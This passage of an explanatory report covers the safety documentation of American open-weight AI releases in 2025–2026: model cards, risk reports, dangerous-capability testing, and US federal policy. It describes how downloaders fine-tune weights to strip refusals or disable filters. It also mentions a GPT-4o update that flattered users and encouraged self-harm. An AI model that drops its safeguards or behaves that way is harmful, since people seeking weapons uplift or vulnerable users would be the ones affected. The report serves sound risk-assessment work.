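# Safety documentation of American open-weight AI models, 2025–2026

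## What an open-weight release is and what is published with it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. With the more familiar hosted model, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send in text and get text back. In 2025 and 2026, American developers, encouraged by the federal government, released open-weight models ranging from a few billion parameters to more than 800 billion. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, so it has to investigate the model's dangers before release. Outsiders must rely mostly on the documents published with the model to judge whether it did.

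### The weights and what a downloader can do with them

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(next token | text so far; θ). Here θ stands for the weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone who has them and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model.

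Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their size is therefore given as two numbers, the total parameters and the active parameters, which are the ones used for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computing each token takes. Beam, from the startup Reflection AI, has 501 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones, as Marshall explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so Marshall calculates that each of its tokens takes about 1.8 times as much compute as a Beam token.

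Memory is the main practical obstacle to running a downloaded model, though the requirement is lower than the parameter counts suggest. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), all 816 billion parameters fit on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, the weights would take up about 1,600 gigabytes, so the claim holds only for a version compressed by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA (2026) gives a minimum of four of its B200 processors or eight of the older H100s. A company or a university department can rent a server of that size. People who don't want to run Muse Spark Open themselves can use one of the seven outside platforms that Meta lists as hosts.

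Customers can use Amazon's Ergo model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model files (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). On Bedrock the model runs on Amazon's machines, where Amazon can block a request or close an account, but Amazon never receives the prompts of people who run the downloaded weights. Amazon (2026) presents this as the appeal of downloading them, writing that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data.

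Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples to change its weights. Developers encourage this. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says Meta's release came with support for two kinds of further training, and NVIDIA (2026) names Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 as companies that have already retrained its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for their own work. Users can also fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing requests or to teach it something harmful.

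A hosted service commonly runs separate programs, called filters, that screen what users type and what the model returns. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, but that anyone with the model can trivially switch them off. A downloader can simply run the model without them. Training builds refusals into the weights, so a downloader has to change the weights to remove them. The paper refers to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

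Users also find prompts that get around the refusals of hosted models, and researchers have undone safeguards using the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. In both cases, however, the developer can see the traffic and change the product.

### Why the safety work moves to before release

Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight one. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. Removing a model from the main download site makes it harder to get, they note, but existing copies continue to work and circulate. Some of those copies will be altered. For example,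 Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models, has republished NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in a converted file format under its own account.

The operator of a hosted model can also check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and enforce its rules. With open weights, there is generally no central point from which to do this, and researchers struggle even to establish how widely people use a given model.

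Developers must do most of the remaining safety work before they release the weights. Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards that matter especially for open-weight models into five groups, in the order they apply during a model's life. The first is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The second is training methods meant to give tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. The third is testing the model under tampering. In adversarial fine-tuning, for example, the developer imitates a hostile user and trains the most harmful version of the model it can, to find out how harmful that version would be. The fourth is staged deployment, which gives people limited access first so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.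 Only the fifth, tracing where models and their descendants end up, takes place mainly after release, and it provides information about harm but doesn't prevent it.

Muse Spark Open is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already introduced as a product. Meta gave the open version additional safety training before publishing the weights. This sequence resembles staged deployment, but only Meta's documents could show whether anything it learned from the earlier period changed the open version.

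Openness also helps safety research. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a near-frontier model in ways a hosted service would not permit. Outsiders can therefore find faults the developer missed and warn people about them. The developer can fix the next version, but the faulty one stays in circulation.

### Base models, instruction-trained models and open data

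A single release may contain several models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in four stages. The first stage used about 20 trillion tokens of code, mathematics, science and general text to produce a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. NVIDIA then fine-tuned the base model on examples of good answers, trained it with reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for good results), and finally had it learn from stronger "teacher" models that guided its own attempts. All four stages together produced the instruction-trained model that most people use.

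NVIDIA published the base model, the instruction-trained model, a compressed copy of the instruction-trained model, and the separate model that scored answers during training. The card for the base model, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces in its *Model Overview*, describes the intended users as developers and researchers building language models. A refusal rate measured on the instruction-trained model is not evidence of how the base model behaves, so a developer that publishes both has to account for each in its safety documents.

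Open weights also differ from open training data and code. Someone with only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot look up what it learned from. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also released its training recipe and several datasets, including 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. The company writes that it discloses all the datasets and releases "major portions" of the text used in the first stage. Disclosing a dataset means naming or describing it, while releasing it lets an outsider search it for, say, virology protocols. Many developers call a release "open source" without publishing any data, so "open-weight" is the safer term because it implies only that the weights are available.

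### The documents that come with a release

A model card is a short document that describes a model's uses, limits, training and test results. The developer's own staff write it, usually for the page where people download the files. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3 Ultra is a full example. It starts with the model's sizes, licence and release date, then covers benchmark scores for two levels of compression, the training stages, the hardware and the intended uses. A card shows what a developer was prepared to state publicly about a model, but it is often too brief to show how the developer reached a result. Casper and colleagues complain that cards frequently leave out how much data a developer filtered or how much computing it used to do so, which makes developers' filters hard to compare. Hugging Face puts a "Model card" tab on a model's page whatever the uploader has written there, so the label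 guarantees little about the contents.

A technical report is longer, and the researchers who built the model write it for other researchers. It covers architecture, data, training and sometimes safety. It is useful because readers can see what a test consisted of and, if the developer has published the tools, run it again. NVIDIA has published the tools and exact settings for many of its capability benchmarks, but for some others it used internal software that it plans to publish later. One report can cover several models, as NVIDIA's does for Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning, so readers have to check which model a result belongs to.

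A risk report, which OpenAI and some others call a system card, covers severe harms and the decision to release the model. The developer's safety staff generally write it, sometimes including results from outside testers. Its core should be dangerous-capability tests, which assess whether the model could materially help someone do things like make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack. Content-safety tests, which check whether the model refuses harmful requests, are much more common. A model can pass these tests by refusing to give out dangerous information even though it has the capability to provide it, and this is the main concern with open weights. The developer may also base its case on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. That argument depends on which existing models the developer picks for comparison.

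The risk framework is a company-wide policy in which the developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Senior management normally approves it, and readers can hold the company to it later. It proves only that the company made a commitment, so readers need a report on the particular model to learn whether the company kept it.

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions all three of these safety documents. Meta writes that it evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report "soon", though the weights were available that day. A report published after the weights can still inform the model's users, but it comes too late for anyone outside the company to use it to argue against the release.

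Lawyers write the licence and the use policy, which set out what a downloader may do. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences with few conditions and no list of forbidden uses. OpenMDW, which NVIDIA uses, is a similarly permissive licence designed for models and the material that comes with them. Meta's Muse Model License has stricter commercial terms. Marshall reports that products built on the model must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and that a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before selling access to the model as a service. A use policy adds prohibited purposes, such as weapons development. Terms like these give a developer grounds to act against a company it can identify, but do very little about an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine. The terms can also depend on how people get access to the model. NVIDIA applies OpenMDW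 to people who download Nemotron 3 Ultra and a different set of terms to those who try it on its website.

### The main American releases, 2025–2026

Several releases followed Nemotron 3 Ultra in quick succession. NVIDIA released the small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model on 11 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (2026), and lists it under the same licence as Ultra. Meta's 30-billion-parameter open model, Muse Glimmer, came before Muse Spark Open, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). Reflection was already comparing Beam with Muse Glimmer on 5 October.

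In the table, "all" means that the model uses every parameter for each token. "None found" means that a search on 5 December 2026 found none. A dash in the last column marks widely published figures without a first-hand source.

| Released | Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active per token | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14B | all | MIT | – |
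| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 (largest) | Google | 27B | all | Gemma Terms of Use | – |
| 13 March 2025 | OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 32B | all | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 109B | 17B | Llama 4 Community License | – |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400B | 17B | Llama 4 Community License | – |
| 16 April 2025 | Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | 8B | all | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 30 April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 14B | all | MIT | – |
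| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B | 5.1B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21B | 3.6B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 2 October 2025 | Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM | 32B | 9B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 20 November 2025 | Olmo 3 (largest) | Ai2 | 32B | all | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31B | all | Apache 2.0 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | Google | 26B | about 4B | Apache 2.0 | – |
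| 4 June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550B | 55B | OpenMDW-1.1 | NVIDIA |
| 11 August 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | 30B | 3B | OpenMDW-1.1 | NVIDIA, SiliconANGLE |
| By 5 October 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | none found | none found | AiSeek, Marshall |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816B | 42B | Muse Model License | Meta |
| 15 October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 120B | 12B | none found | NVIDIA |
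| 16 October 2026 | Beam | Reflection AI | 501B | 23B | Apache 2.0 | Marshall |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 598B displayed, perhaps about twice that | none found | Amazon's own | Amazon, Amazon |
| None found | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | NVIDIA | 74B | 9B | OpenMDW-1.1 | Unsloth |

The rows for Ai2 (a nonprofit research institute), IBM and Microsoft stop at 2025, but the three may have released models in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, another startup, is also one of the American developers. Amazon lists the lab's Inkling 2 Small among the open-weight models it compares with Ergo, but the search found no date, size or licence for the lab's model.

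Hugging Face displays 598 billion parameters for Ergo, but this may be an undercount. Amazon tags the files as using a 4-bit number format, and software often packs two 4-bit numbers into one stored byte. A site that counts stored bytes would then report only about half the parameters.

A model's capabilities are also hard to infer from its size. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, Amazon reports 42.0 for Beam and 3.7 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, although Nemotron is slightly larger. Amazon ran those tests itself and has a competing model to promote, and NVIDIA reports 71.9 for the same Nemotron model on a different programming test, SWE-Bench Verified. Even allowing for that, the parameter count is a poor guide to which releases need testing for severe harms.

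## How to assemble and mark a release's safety documents

Developers often spread a release's safety information over several documents, written at different times and sometimes about different versions of the model. A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which version the testers used and whether it is the one people can download. The easiest order is to identify the model and its release date, gather the documents, and then judge their contents.

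### Fixing the model, the date and the documents

The first things to record are the model's full name, including its size and version number, and the date its weights became available to download, which can differ from the announcement date. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each model's files. Each change has an identifier that can be cited to specify exactly which version of the files is under discussion. The history also shows whether the developer has edited the model card since release.

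The next step is to collect the model card, technical report, risk report, licence and use policy, along with any papers the card cites and any reports by outside testers. The collection should also include the version of the risk framework that applied on release day, because companies revise and rename these frameworks. Zhang (2026) surveyed twelve developers' frameworks in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and listed Meta's as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0, dated 8 April 2026. Six months later, Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open cited a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

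Some reviewers look at only one document. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives no credit for details that a developer published elsewhere, so that outsiders can find all the evidence in one place. That is a fair way to judge a report, but a reader who wants to know what a developer disclosed should count every public document.

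The next step is to record whether each document appeared before, with or after the weights. It also helps to record the testing dates separately, so that a reader can see how long the testers had and whether the developer could have acted on the results. For example, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, states that it had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how much time they allowed for interpreting results before deployment.

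The last thing to record is which checkpoints each test covered. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular point in training. Nemotron 3 Ultra needs separate entries for its base, instruction-trained and compressed models. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, so a compressed copy needs its own test even if the original was tested. If the developer tested only an earlier checkpoint, McCaslin and colleagues expect an estimate of how much its capabilities differ from those of the released one.

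### The eight items

With the documents in order, the reader can go through the same eight items for every developer.

| Item | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | Results for each severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Tests with refusals removed | Scores from a version that does not refuse, or a count of refusals during the test |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Scores after the developer has trained the model to be as harmful as possible |
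| Data filtering | What the developer removed from the training data, how much, and with what effect |
| Tested durability of safeguards | Which attacks testers tried on the safeguards, and how much effort it took to break them |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the model, with what access, when, and what they found |
| A stated release rule | Which result would have stopped or limited the release |
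| Arrangements after release | A channel for reporting problems, tracking of altered copies, plans for new tests |

The items draw mainly on work by Casper and colleagues and on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The newer proposal comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in what the rules require.

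The domains come first because a test in one domain is weak evidence about another. Zhang found that nearly all published frameworks set limits for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and offensive cyber operations, so these are the minimum to look for. Tse and colleagues add large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

Items two and three are needed because a downloader can remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model should assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, which may be far more than the released version will provide. Removing refusals reveals what the model can already do, and adversarial fine-tuning also shows what an attacker could add. Prompting alone gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so they consider fine-tuning tests necessary before an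 open release. They would accept simpler evaluation for models well below the frontier, and it would be unreasonable to expect a full set of these tests for a small model that trails many existing ones.

Data filtering is useful because people who download a model cannot reactivate knowledge it never learned. Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences available. A developer ought to report what it filtered, since saying only that it "filtered harmful content" is of little use. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to build lasting safeguards, while filtering for toxic language or very narrow topics does not. They also describe an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Filtering need not require much computing.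 In that work it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

The fifth item specifies *tested* durability because people who invent safeguards tend to overestimate how durable they are. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but that even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

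Outside review counters the same tendency if the reviewers have enough access and independence. Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have the weights and the model's internal states, since attackers will have both. Money and favours can affect independence, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) usefully discloses that Los Alamos National Laboratory funded the work and OpenAI provided access to the models. SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, which extend a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

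A release rule connects test results to a decision. Tse and colleagues propose three zones. A developer may release the weights in full if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, should restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and should suspend it if the model crosses a "red line". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Many developers will instead argue from marginal risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge openness. But if each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a series of acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in risk, as both Tse and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues note. A good rule therefore sets an absolute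 limit on risk as well as comparing the model with earlier releases.

Arrangements after release come last because they can achieve the least. A developer can still take reports of problems, watch for altered copies on public sites, warn users, and retest the model when new tools or training methods make the old results doubtful.

### The four marks

Each item gets one of four marks: none found; claimed; reported with method and result; reviewed or reproducible by outsiders.

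If a search for information about data filtering, for example, turns up nothing, the mark is "none found", with the date of the search. If the card contains only the sentence "we removed hazardous biology text from the training data", the mark is "claimed". If the developer also describes the filter, gives the share of documents it removed, and reports that the model's score on a virology quiz fell from 60% to 35%, the mark is "reported with method and result". For the highest mark, a named outsider must have checked the work, or the developer must have published enough for an outsider to repeat it.

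When marking documents, it is important to distinguish claims about safety from reports of tests. McCaslin and colleagues set 28 criteria for reporting a test, and few documents will meet them all. A workable minimum is the version tested, the number and kind of questions or tasks, the safeguards active at the time, and a score with something to compare it to. Without these, a reader cannot tell what the developer did. A long passage about a company's commitment to safety may contain no results. Casper and colleagues marked documents by length, from no mention to a dedicated section, and warn that their table does not measure substance.

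The top mark is easier to reach for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because outsiders already have the model and need only the test. Some tests, however, are too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold hazardous details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same allowance makes sense here, because otherwise the most careful biological testing would get the lowest marks.

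The marks describe what a developer disclosed, so a model could earn the highest mark for a test showing that it is dangerous. The marks should not be added into a total, because that would count an email address for reporting problems as heavily as adversarial fine-tuning. Low marks are likely to be common. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models against their own set of four evaluation practices. One family met all four, and most met none.

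### Reading a dangerous-capability test

A detailed report on a hosted model is useful for practice. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the model for CBRN, cyber and automated AI research risks and concludes that it was safe to release. The model scored 0.84 out of 1 on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons.

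Even when the domain is clear, readers can't interpret a score without knowing what threat it represents. Amazon's framework sets its limit at a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Zhang found that NVIDIA's framework described no attacker in either the CBRN or the cyber domain, while the startup Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The assumed attacker determines how a tester should run the test. Someone with a large budget can try a model hundreds of times and fine-tune it between attempts, so a test that allows five tries represents a much weaker attacker.

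The next thing to check is the human baseline. Krishna and colleagues compare Nova Premier's score of 0.84 with that of an earlier Amazon model, which was two percentage points lower, and with the typical range for leading models. This shows how Nova Premier compares with other models but not whether it knows more than a biology graduate. When a report does claim "expert-level" performance, McCaslin and colleagues advise checking how many experts took the test, their fields, how long they had, and whether they could use the internet. Tired or unpaid experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

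Refusals can make a model look safer than it is. In one cyber task, Nova Premier worked out how to attack a program, but Amazon's content filters blocked the final code. Krishna and colleagues attribute some of its other failures to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. The success rate therefore reflects both the model's ability and its safeguards, which may be reasonable for a hosted service but not for an open-weight model. Ideally, a report gives scores both with and without safeguards, because removing them can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures in place.

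Testers' efforts to draw out a capability, known as elicitation, can change the result as much as the choice of model. A reader should look for the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, the limits on time or text, and any fine-tuning. Krishna and colleagues counted a cyber task as solved only if the model managed it in a single response, which makes success harder for the model and so makes it easier for the developer to report low capability.

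Finally, the testers should have decided beforehand what score would matter. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has them, and calls for more testing. A developer can file such a threshold with an outside body before the test, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. Amazon describes its threshold in words, and there is no obvious way to tell how close a quiz score of 0.84 comes to it.

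### Quizzes, agent tasks, red-teaming and human trials

Knowledge quizzes are the easiest dangerous-capability tests to run and repeat. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's ability. Nova Premier scored 0.84 on WMDP-Bio but 0.23 on BioLP-Bench, where it had to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures without being given options. The two tests also differ in content, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a high quiz score as evidence of practical skill. A very low score on an easy quiz is more informative, since a model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to guide anyone through the work.

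Agent tasks require the model to act, usually by running commands over many steps. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Krishna and colleagues used forty of these challenges. In an easy one, Nova Premier identified a compressed file, unpacked it, ran it and reported the answer. Success is easy to score and hard to fake, but failure may result from the tools or the time limit rather than the model's lack of ability.

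In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and judge the model's responses. The firm Nemesys Insights gave Nova Premier 120 prompts about biology, and three experts graded each response without knowing its source or seeing one another's scores. Experts notice dangerous details that an automatic grader would miss. But the results depend on who the experts are and how long they spend, so they are difficult to compare between developers.

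Trials with human participants come closest to measuring whether access to a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

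There were too few successes to tell whether the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large hindrance and a large benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their combined estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, again with wide uncertainty.

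The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not using them to their full ability. A trial with beginners can therefore understate what a skilled user would get from the same model. A quiz can also overstate what a beginner will achieve in the laboratory. Trial results go out of date quickly, too. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its weak result is no reassurance about the far more capable models of late 2026.

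### What zero successes and high refusal rates mean

Suppose a model fails a task in all of 30 independent attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true success rate could therefore still be almost 10%. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit after n failures is roughly 3/n. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts.

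A 10% success rate is serious if the attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be about 96%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test works. If a broken tool made the task impossible, 300 failures would be no more informative than one.

A model that refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests has passed a content-safety test, but the test doesn't measure the model's capability. Two models can both score 98% even if only one is capable of explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. The difference appears once someone removes the refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough to do that. An attacker can even get the model to write the examples.

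The Nemesys exercise produced evidence about both content safety and capability. On content safety, Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected another 18% and answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. On capability, the experts gave the direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, though not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's biological threshold.

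### Common misreadings

The easiest mistake is to mark an unreported test as failed. If a release's documents contain nothing about cyberattacks, the developer may have skipped the test, run it and kept the results private, or published them somewhere the search missed. Casper and colleagues give the same warning about their own survey. An unreported test doesn't count as a pass either, because a developer that wants credit for a test can publish the results.

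People also mistake frameworks for tests, partly because of the titles. NVIDIA's framework is titled *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which sounds like the results of an assessment. It can support a mark for a stated release rule if it contains one that applies to open models, but it can't support a mark for testing.

A third error is to use a closed model's safety results as evidence that an open one is safe. Amazon judged Nova Premier safe on the assumption that it would have refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. Only the refusals would remain in downloaded weights, so the finding is weak evidence about Amazon's open-weight Ergo. Even when a developer releases the weights of a model it has already hosted, Tse and colleagues treat the change in release method as a reason to repeat the affected tests. A comparison with a closed model can still help if the developer runs both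 models on the same tests, without safeguards, and the open one is clearly weaker. The developer then has to show that the closed model's capabilities were acceptable without its filters.

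## Which disclosures American releasers were required or asked to make

In 2025 and 2026, the federal government asked American developers to let it test some of their models, but it did not ask them to publish the results. California and the European Union required documents, some of them public. However, most American open-weight models probably used too little computing in training to trigger the strictest requirements.

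### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The plan, as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces it, gives several practical reasons to favour open models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan also gives a strategic reason, that open models could become global standards, and so calls for America to have leading ones "founded on American values".

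*America's AI Action Plan* leaves the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's role is to create a supportive environment, and the recommended steps concern access to computing power, research strategy and adoption by smaller businesses. None of these steps calls for developers to test a model or document its risks. The plan's official web page lists open models under accelerating innovation, alongside removing regulation.

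The plan discusses severe risks in its part on diplomacy and security. It warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of CBRN weapons and explosives. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers. The passage doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so it would cover an open model that was capable enough. It doesn't mention publishing the results, although the plan elsewhere recommends publishing evaluations of whether Chinese models censor content or repeat Communist Party talking points.

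CAISI's duties include unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to a January 2026 hearing paper from the House Science Committee. Its parent agency already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish open-weight models, but these general agreements don't show that CAISI tested any particular one.

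### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called it a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can voluntarily give the government access to the models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

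The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It doesn't mention open weights or ask anyone to publish a test, a score or a release decision. The government gets access under confidentiality rules. The benchmark is classified, so a developer probably could not tell the public how close its model came to the threshold. Only cyber capabilities count towards the designation, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

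The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and that narrow criteria could create gaps in coverage. In August, reporters learned that the framework excluded open models.

### The exemption for open models

The White House showed its framework to leading AI companies on 4 August 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It also stated that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

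Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American products, which is the best argument for leaving them out. The argument for including them is that the government has fewer options once the weights are public. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a hosted model with advanced cyber capabilities. No developer could suspend access to weights that people had already downloaded.

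Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. By 13 August, WIRED was reporting that the White House planned to do so. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) summarised the report as saying that open models could come under the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), an official expected the extension within months and set the threshold at the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which would leave less capable open models exempt.

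The motive was partly commercial. Some officials worried that if only closed models could get official approval, customers would avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to make them. They also recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow development.

The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right was calling for its publication, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered as an unanswered question. A search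 on 5 December 2026 found neither a published framework nor confirmation that it now included open models.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Whether testing is voluntary or compulsory, outsiders cannot see the results unless someone publishes them. A model card that mentioned a federal test without its method and result would receive only the mark "claimed".

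### What the state and EU laws require

The binding duties to publish came from elsewhere. Compute, in these laws, means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

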